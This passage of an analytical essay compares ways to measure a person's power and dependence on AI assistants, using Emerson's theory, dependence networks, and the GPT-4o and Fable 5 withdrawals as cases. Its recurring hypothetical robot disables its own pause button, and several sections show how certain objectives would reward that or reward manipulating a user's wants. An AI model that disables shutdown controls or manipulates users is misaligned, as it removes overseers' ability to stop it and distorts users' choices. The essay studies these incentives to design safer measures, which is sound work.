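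Both sides had some leverage. OpenAI wanted to keep its subscribers, so thousands of people complaining at once could get a concession that one person could not. This resembles a coalition in Emerson's theory, although the users had no organisation and could not bind each other to leave. OpenAI could still decide who got the model back and on what terms. People who had used GPT-4o for free now had to buy a subscription to talk to it in ChatGPT.

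That condition is the closest OpenAI came in this episode to making a demand backed by dependence. The number of free users who subscribed to recover GPT-4o would help show how much power their attachment gave the company. Without that figure, the protests show only that some people cared strongly, and the loudest users may not have been typical. There is no good reason to think OpenAI removed the model to sell it back, since the reaction seems to have surprised the company. But Emerson's theory concerns what a party could obtain, so OpenAI's intentions don't determine how much power it had.

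The users' success lasted only until February 2026, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again. By then people had had six months to try other models, and anyone who had become less attached to GPT-4o in that time lost less when it was removed.

### When Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models because of a government order that applied even to the company's own foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Customers could not get the models back by paying more or protesting to Anthropic, because Anthropic was not free to restore them.

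Customers had other options, including Anthropic's older models and competitors' models, though how well these worked must have depended on the task. Someone drafting ordinary letters could probably have used an older Claude model with little trouble. A company that had built software around Fable 5 might have had to rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests before relying on another model. If that took longer than the 19 days between the order and the start of restored access, the company would have been better off waiting, but nobody could have known on June 12 how long the wait would be.

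News coverage dealt mainly with the dispute between the company and the government. Xinhua, for example, reports nothing about what customers did. To judge how much customers depended on Anthropic, we would need to know how many moved to a competitor, how much work they lost and how many came back in July. If most came back, Fable 5 may have been much better than the alternatives, or customers may never have cancelled their accounts.

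The government most clearly gained leverage, because Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's permission to offer the models and no other agency could grant it. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (ABC News, 2026) links the ban to cybersecurity concerns. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the controls after reviewing national security concerns, and that Anthropic had worked with the government. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to satisfy the department's reviewers, whether or not it agreed with them.

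Anthropic's competitors may have gained customers during the three weeks, but they would have gained power over those customers only if the customers then found it hard to leave. Anthropic probably lost leverage over its customers, because the episode gave them a reason to keep a second provider ready. A company that spent July making its software work with two firms' models would have been less dependent on Anthropic than before the order, even if it went back to using Fable 5 every day.

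## Measuring options and dependence together

On the day before Anthropic disabled Fable 5, two of its customers could have had the same empowerment even if only one of them had an account with a second provider. To tell them apart, an analyst would have to record both what each customer could do and how much of that depended on Anthropic. Several methods could do this. The borrower, the importer whose tools the assistant replaced, and the robot with a pause button are good tests of these methods, because empowerment and POWER left out something important in all three cases.

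### A pair of scores

The simplest method is to report power with help next to fallback power. The analyst can calculate both without knowing what the person wants. The builder with one lender has 2.32 bits with help and 0 bits of fallback power, while the builder with two has 2.32 bits of each. The importer has 4 and 2 bits if she keeps her own tools, and 5 and 0 if the assistant replaces them.

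The pause button is a harder case. In Heitzig and Potham's scoring, a working button adds 1 bit to the person's power as long as the robot exists. If we define her fallback power as the power she has once the robot is permanently gone, the robot's four choices compare as follows.

| Robot's choice | Power with help | Fallback power |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her tools, pause button works | 5 bits | 2 bits |
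| Keeps her tools, pause button disabled | 4 bits | 2 bits |
| Replaces her tools, pause button works | 6 bits | 0 bits |
| Replaces her tools, pause button disabled | 5 bits | 0 bits |

The top and bottom rows have the same power with help, 5 bits, but differ in fallback power. Even together, the two measures don't show whether she can stop the robot. In the top row, 4 of the 5 bits come from trading options and 1 from the button, while in the bottom row all 5 come from trading options. An analyst who cares about the button has to report it separately.

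A pair also leaves open which situation is better when one number rises and the other falls. An assistant's objective has to settle that somehow, and an obvious way is to penalise the withdrawal gap. With h for power with help, f for fallback power and λ for the strength of the penalty,

score = h − λ(h − f) = (1 − λ)h + λf

So the penalised score is a weighted average of the two numbers. An assistant would maximise the same average if it expected to be absent for a share λ of the time. Below λ = 1/3, the assistant replaces the importer's tools. Between 1/3 and 1, it adds its help and leaves the tools alone. At 1, it has no reason to help her, because her score is 2 bits whether or not it helps. Above 1, it does best by refusing to help.

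Even a penalty below 1 discourages useful help. At λ = 0.9, giving the importer 2 more bits raises the score by only 0.2, so a minor drawback could outweigh it. A blind man who uses an assistant to read his post aloud has a large gap for as long as he uses it, but leaving his letters unread would be a bad way to close the gap.

### One firm or all AI

Fallback power also depends on who withdraws. Suppose the importer could switch at once to a rival company's assistant that covers seven countries, including the three she can reach with her own tools.

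| Situation | Fallback if her operator withdraws | Fallback if every AI company withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant added to her own tools | 8 outcomes, 3 bits | 4 outcomes, 2 bits |
| Assistant replaced her own tools | 8 outcomes, 3 bits | 1 outcome, 0 bits |

Losing her own tools makes no difference if only the operator withdraws, but it reduces her empowerment by 2 bits if all AI companies do. Her exposure to a general ban or a long internet failure depends on the right-hand column, while the operator's bargaining power depends on the middle one. An analyst who considered only the withdrawal of single firms could record no loss even if a whole profession forgot its skills, provided that two firms stayed in business. One who considered only the withdrawal of all AI would treat a competitive market as a monopoly.

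Researchers in *multi-agent systems*, the study of programs that pursue their own goals and interact with one another, developed the *dependence network*, a map of who needs whom, and for what. *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents* (Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta, 1992) described how one agent's dependence on another predicts the other's power to influence it. *A Social Reasoning Mechanism Based On Dependence Networks* (Sichman, Conte and colleagues, 1994) turned the idea into a method by which agents reason about each other.

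*On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sichman and Demazeau, 2001) gives exact definitions of autonomy and dependence. Each agent records the goals, possible actions, resources and plans of every agent it knows. An agent is autonomous for a goal if it can perform every action in at least one of its plans for that goal. It is dependent if it has plans for the goal but each includes an action it cannot perform. It then depends on any agent that can perform a missing action. These relations hold even if no agent is aware of them.

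Drawing this network for the importer shows that what we have been calling her own tools always included another person, her cousin. Counting outcomes did not show this. Suppose that every purchase takes a letter, which she can write, and a contract check, which she can't do. Before she had the assistant, she depended on her cousin for contract checks, and if he had withdrawn, her 4 outcomes would have shrunk to 1. Once she had the assistant, she no longer depended on her cousin, because either he or the assistant could check a contract.

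These definitions, however, don't capture how a second lender improves the builder's position. He now depends on both lenders, and his tie to the first looks the same as before. Capturing the improvement requires a label for the whole pattern of ties. In *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, which applies the approach to people and artificial agents together, Falcone and Castelfranchi call the pattern *OR-dependence* when any one of several agents would be enough and *AND-dependence* when the dependent agent needs all of them. With two lenders, the builder has OR-dependence. If he needed both a lender and a guarantor, he would have AND-dependence, and either could block the loan.

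Brainov and Sandholm's *Power, Dependence and Stability in Multiagent Plans* (1999) generalises the model so that an agent can depend on a group. In their version, the builder can do without either bank but depends on the two together. Similarly, the importer can do without any one AI company but may depend on the industry.

### Weighting the gap by what the person wants

A goal-by-goal list also makes it possible to count some goals more than others. Sichman and Demazeau give each goal an importance and each action and resource a cost. An analyst could use such weights to calculate

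D = sum over goals g of w(g) × [V(g with help) − V(g without)]

where w(g) is how much the person wants goal g, and V, between 0 and 1, is how fully she can attain it. If she wants a goal more, D rises in proportion to the gap for that goal. If the goal becomes easier to reach without help, V(g without) rises and D falls. D therefore moves in both of Emerson's directions, provided that the help does increase her chances.

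For a single goal that the intermediary makes certain, D is investment × (1 − availability). The shorthand version of Emerson's theory instead divides investment by availability, which can give a very different result.

| Investment | Availability | Quotient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose investment is the value of a loan in thousands of euros and availability is the chance of getting the same loan elsewhere. A builder who cares only about his average gain would pay a fee of up to €9,000 in the first row and €990 in the second. The difference equals these sums, but the quotient is the same in both rows, which implies equal dependence. In the bottom row, the builder is certain to get the loan elsewhere, yet the quotient is 10. An availability of zero makes the quotient infinite even for something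 he hardly wants.

The quotient does fit Emerson's phrase "inversely proportional" more literally. Both formulas make dependence rise with investment and fall with availability, so evidence of those patterns can't distinguish between them. A better test would compare people like those in the second and third rows. The quotient implies that the lender has five times as much power over the second builder as over the third, and the difference implies roughly the reverse. Cook and Yamagishi's version of the theory also uses a difference, and its exact predictions were less accurate than those of rival theories, so the difference's mathematical advantages don't establish it as a law of bargaining.

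D works well for the borrower. If he wants one particular house, which gets a weight of 1, D is 1 when there is one lender and 0 when there are two. The Christmas calendars that inflated the lender's transfer empowerment get a weight of 0, so they don't affect D.

Adding up the goals overstates the importer's dependence because she can buy from only one country. Before subtracting the cost of her tools, Portugal is worth €2,000 a month to her and Vietnam €2,600. If she has kept her own tools and loses the assistant, she can no longer buy from Vietnam, so D is €2,600. But she would go back to buying from Portugal, so her real loss is only €600. If the assistant has replaced her tools, losing it rules out both countries, so D is €4,600, but her real loss is €2,600. Adding up the goals is correct if she can pursue them side by side. If she has to choose between them, the analyst should subtract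 the value of her best plan without help from the value of her best plan with it.

D can also fall when the robot disables its pause button, even though it should rise. Suppose that one of the person's goals is for the robot to be off. While the button works, she can attain this goal, and she would also attain it if the robot left for good, so the goal adds nothing to D. If the robot disables the button, V(g with help) falls to 0 while V(g without) stays at 1, and the goal lowers D by its full weight. An objective that penalised D would therefore reward the robot for disabling its own pause button. The analyst can fix this by comparing the best that the robot could do for each goal with the worst. For this goal, the difference is 0 while the button works, because she can turn the robot off whatever it does. Disabling the button raises the difference to 1, so D rises.

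The main drawback of D is that somebody has to find out what the person wants. As Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, theorists often try to avoid this because a measure meant to predict the behaviour of agents with unknown goals should not depend on those goals. Researchers who build assistants have a more practical reason. An assistant that guesses the wrong goal may push a block onto the right one, and weighting by wants brings that risk back.

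It also gives an assistant something to manipulate. Falcone and Castelfranchi list ways for one agent to make another dependent. It can take away the other's resources or skills, give the other a new goal that it can't achieve alone, or make competitors seem less capable or less willing. A penalty on D would discourage the first two, but it would also reward an assistant for talking the importer out of wanting Vietnam. Fixing the weights before the assistant starts work would remove that incentive, but the measure would then ignore any real change of mind.

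Disparaging competitors can leave D unchanged if the analyst calculates D from the facts. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore separate objective dependence from the parties' beliefs about it, and argue that beliefs guide negotiation. An importer who had never heard of the rival assistant would give in to her operator as if the rival did not exist. Calculating D only from the alternatives she knows about would capture this, but it would also give her assistant a reason to tell her about the rival or to exaggerate the rival's quality.

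### Scoring only the worst case

A stricter method scores what the person could still achieve if the intermediary behaved as badly as possible, so it excludes any help that somebody could withdraw. Game theory formalizes this with the *effectivity function*, which lists the sets of outcomes that each group of players can force. Grossi and Turrini's *Dependence Theory via Game Theory* defines a group as able to force a set of outcomes if it has a strategy that keeps the result inside that set whatever everyone else does.

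By himself, the builder can force only one specific outcome, staying put. A second bank doesn't change this, because both banks might refuse. But the builder and the second bank together can force any of the four houses. The worst case therefore depends on who the analyst assumes will cooperate with the builder.

In *Dependence in games and dependence games*, Grossi and Turrini define a class of games in which coalitions can force outcomes only where their members depend on each other. This suggests checking, for any claim about fallback power, whether the alternative partner has its own reason to make the deal. The second bank is a real alternative for the builder only if it wants his business enough to lend to him. A rival AI company with no spare computing capacity might have no reason to take on the importer, however good its assistant.

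If the worst the assistant can do is withdraw, this method gives the importer 2 bits when she keeps her tools and 0 when the assistant replaces them. That ranking is sensible, but she also has 2 bits if she never uses an assistant, so the score gives no reason to offer her one. The method also treats a one-in-a-million chance of refusal the same as a certain refusal.

The method handles the pause button better than the pair of scores does. A malfunctioning robot might cancel the importer's orders as well as stop helping. If she had kept her tools and could pause the robot, she would still have at least 2 bits, but she might have none if it had disabled the button. A robot that maximised her worst case would therefore have a reason to build a button that it couldn't later disable.

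Philip Pettit's account of freedom as *non-domination* gives a moral reason for such severity, since an operator's good intentions don't make the importer free. But Pettit's standard is narrower than a plain worst case because it leaves out accidents, such as a failed hard disk, and interference that she controls, such as the overnight hold on large orders. A score based on non-domination would take the worst case only over things that somebody could choose to do to her and that she couldn't adequately check. Deciding what counts as an adequate check takes political judgement, which neither empowerment nor POWER provides.

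### Forbidding any fall in fallback power

Another approach lets the assistant raise power with help as much as it likes, provided fallback power doesn't fall. This rule allows adding an assistant to the importer's tools, which leaves her fallback power at 2 bits, but not replacing her tools, which reduces it to 0. In the builder's town, the rule allows a second bank to open but forbids the two banks from agreeing to refuse the same people.

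The rule removes the two choices that replace the importer's tools for the robot that expects never to fail. Of the remaining choices, leaving the pause button working scores 4.62 and disabling it scores 4.00, so the robot leaves the button working. Without the rule, its best choice was to replace her tools and disable the button.

But that protection is indirect. Disabling the button doesn't break the rule, because she would have 2 bits after the robot left either way. If she had relied on the robot for 10 bits from the start, the rule would let it disable the button, and the objective might well favour doing so. The rule also doesn't protect people who start with no fallback power. A builder with only one lender has 0 bits without that lender, so the lender can offer him eight houses instead of four, and become more important to him, without breaking the rule.

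Counting in bits leaves another loophole. The assistant could take away the importer's access to Portugal and teach her to buy from a country she has no use for, and her fallback power would still be 2 bits. Tarsney's simplest definition of power closes this loophole without relying on her preferences. It compares the *lotteries* an agent could choose, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. One situation gives at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery that the other offers. Under such a rule, the importer's new fallback options would have to include all her old ones.

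Such a rule would forbid a lot. Tarsney points out that most choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so this definition will rarely rank real options. Under it, gaining thirty fallback countries would not make up for losing Portugal, even if the importer had never bought anything there.

The rule also needs a baseline. If it compares her fallback power with last year's, it would blame the assistant even for unrelated changes, such as her cousin moving away. Comparing her fallback power with what it would have been without the assistant's actions avoids this problem, but that level can only be guessed. She may also decide that language lessons are a waste of money. Letting her waive the protection would respect that decision, but it would also give the assistant a reason to persuade her to do so.

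### Subtracting what the intermediary needs

None of these methods measures what the intermediary stands to lose, but Emerson's power advantage includes it. When the importer had her own tools, she depended on the operator for €200 a month and paid it €400. Without them, she depended on it for €2,100 and paid it €500. Suppose that serving her costs the operator €100 a month either way, and that it couldn't replace her with another customer. The operator then depends on her for €300 a month when she has her tools and €400 when she doesn't.

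| Situation | Her dependence | Operator's dependence | Operator's power advantage | Average dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant added to her own tools | €200 | €300 | −€100 | €250 |
| Assistant replaced her own tools | €2,100 | €400 | €1,700 | €1,250 |

She has a slight advantage while she keeps her tools and a large disadvantage once she loses them. The last column shows what Emerson called the *cohesion* of a relation. Cohesion matters because an assistant told to minimise its operator's advantage might leave the importer as dependent as before and give her control over something the operator badly needs. Reporting cohesion alongside the advantage would show this, since each party's dependence on the other can be calculated from the two numbers.

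Subtraction also requires a common scale. Euros provide one, but €400 means almost nothing to a large company, while €2,100 is most of what the importer earns from Vietnam. If the analyst instead measured how much each party wanted what the other supplied, somebody would have to decide how to compare a person's livelihood with a company's profits.

This is the only method here that treats a working pause button as a form of power over the robot. A robot that must keep running to pursue its objective depends on the person who can pause it. Disabling the button ends that dependence but doesn't change her dependence on the robot. Her threat to pause the robot is weak, though, if she would lose 5 bits by doing so.

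Falcone and Castelfranchi propose a formula for bargaining strength that also looks at both sides. It covers every agent that could do what the person needs and that needs something in return:

negotiating potential = sum over such agents of (its ability × the person's ability to repay it) / (1 + number of competitors for its help)

Suppose that a perfectly capable bank needs the builder's repayments, that he is certain to make them, and that nine other builders are competing for its attention. His potential is 1/10. A second bank in the same position raises it to 2/10, while a bank with no other customers would add 1 and a bank that needed nothing from him would add 0. The formula accounts for alternatives on both sides, as Emerson's theory requires, but it treats need as yes or no, so a builder who is desperate for a loan scores the same as one who is merely interested.

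Grossi and Turrini show that comparing two parties can miss exchanges that involve a third. They define dependence as the need for a favour. One player depends on another for an outcome if the second player's part in it is the best that player could do for the first. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, mutual cooperation needs a favour from both players. Favours can also run in a circle. A builder may need a bank, the bank may need a law firm, and the law firm may need the builder to finish its offices. Each pair looks one-sided, but the three can make a deal in which everybody gets something.

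They prove that an outcome rests on such exchanges exactly when it would be stable if the players swapped strategies in some way. They illustrate this with a race in which the prize goes to the owner of the slower horse. Both riders dawdle until somebody suggests that they change horses, and then each rides as fast as possible. An analyst applying this to the importer would also have to examine the operator's own suppliers and regulators. A large power advantage over her may be hard to use if the operator depends on somebody who depends on her.

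### Power over nobody in particular

All of these methods except the power advantage and D start from a score for one person. Emerson would have objected to that score, because he thought such "generalized power" was probably meaningless. He argued that the traits and possessions that give someone power in one relation vary endlessly in their relevance to other relations. We can't tell from an empowerment of 5 bits whether the importer can make a supplier lower its price. A small workshop with no other buyers might have to, while a factory with a full order book could ignore her.

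He also observed that power relations are often intransitive. Ann may dominate Bill, Bill may dominate Carl, and Carl may dominate Ann. A single power score per person cannot represent this cycle, because Ann's score would have to be both higher and lower than Carl's.

The best reply is that the AI measures concern a different ability. *Power and luck* (2012) describes the political theorist Keith Dowding's distinction between *outcome power*, which he defines as the ability "to bring about or help bring about outcomes", and *social power*, the ability to do so by deliberately changing other people's incentives. A woman with a boat can cross a lake whether or not anyone lives on the other side, so she can do more than a woman without one. Empowerment and POWER are meant to measure this sort of ability. The circle of Ann, Bill and Carl doesn't count against them, because a higher score doesn't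 imply that the person who has it would win a dispute.

Emerson partly allowed for this reply, accepting in a footnote that power might be generalised across a limited set of relations if researchers carefully analysed what connected those relations. Ben-Naim and Lorini's *Evaluating Power of Agents from Dependence Relations* derives agents' power from their dependence relations.

Outcome power also has difficulties. Tarsney proves that no goal-independent notion of power that most agents would have reason to pursue can rank every pair of options. One of the paper's examples shows how an extra option can fail to matter. Going up gives an agent a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. Going down lets it choose between two lotteries, with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we treat the outcomes as interchangeable, going down offers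 more power, since it includes a relabelled copy of the lottery from going up, plus another lottery. But an agent should always go up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and always go down if it prefers outcome 2. If goals are drawn evenly, each choice is equally likely to be the better one.

The reply also works only if people read the scores as describing what someone can do at present. The importer's 5 bits depend on the operator's cooperation, so it is misleading to take them to mean that she is secure or that others have little hold over her. To measure someone's hold over her, the analyst has to name that party, as Emerson insisted.
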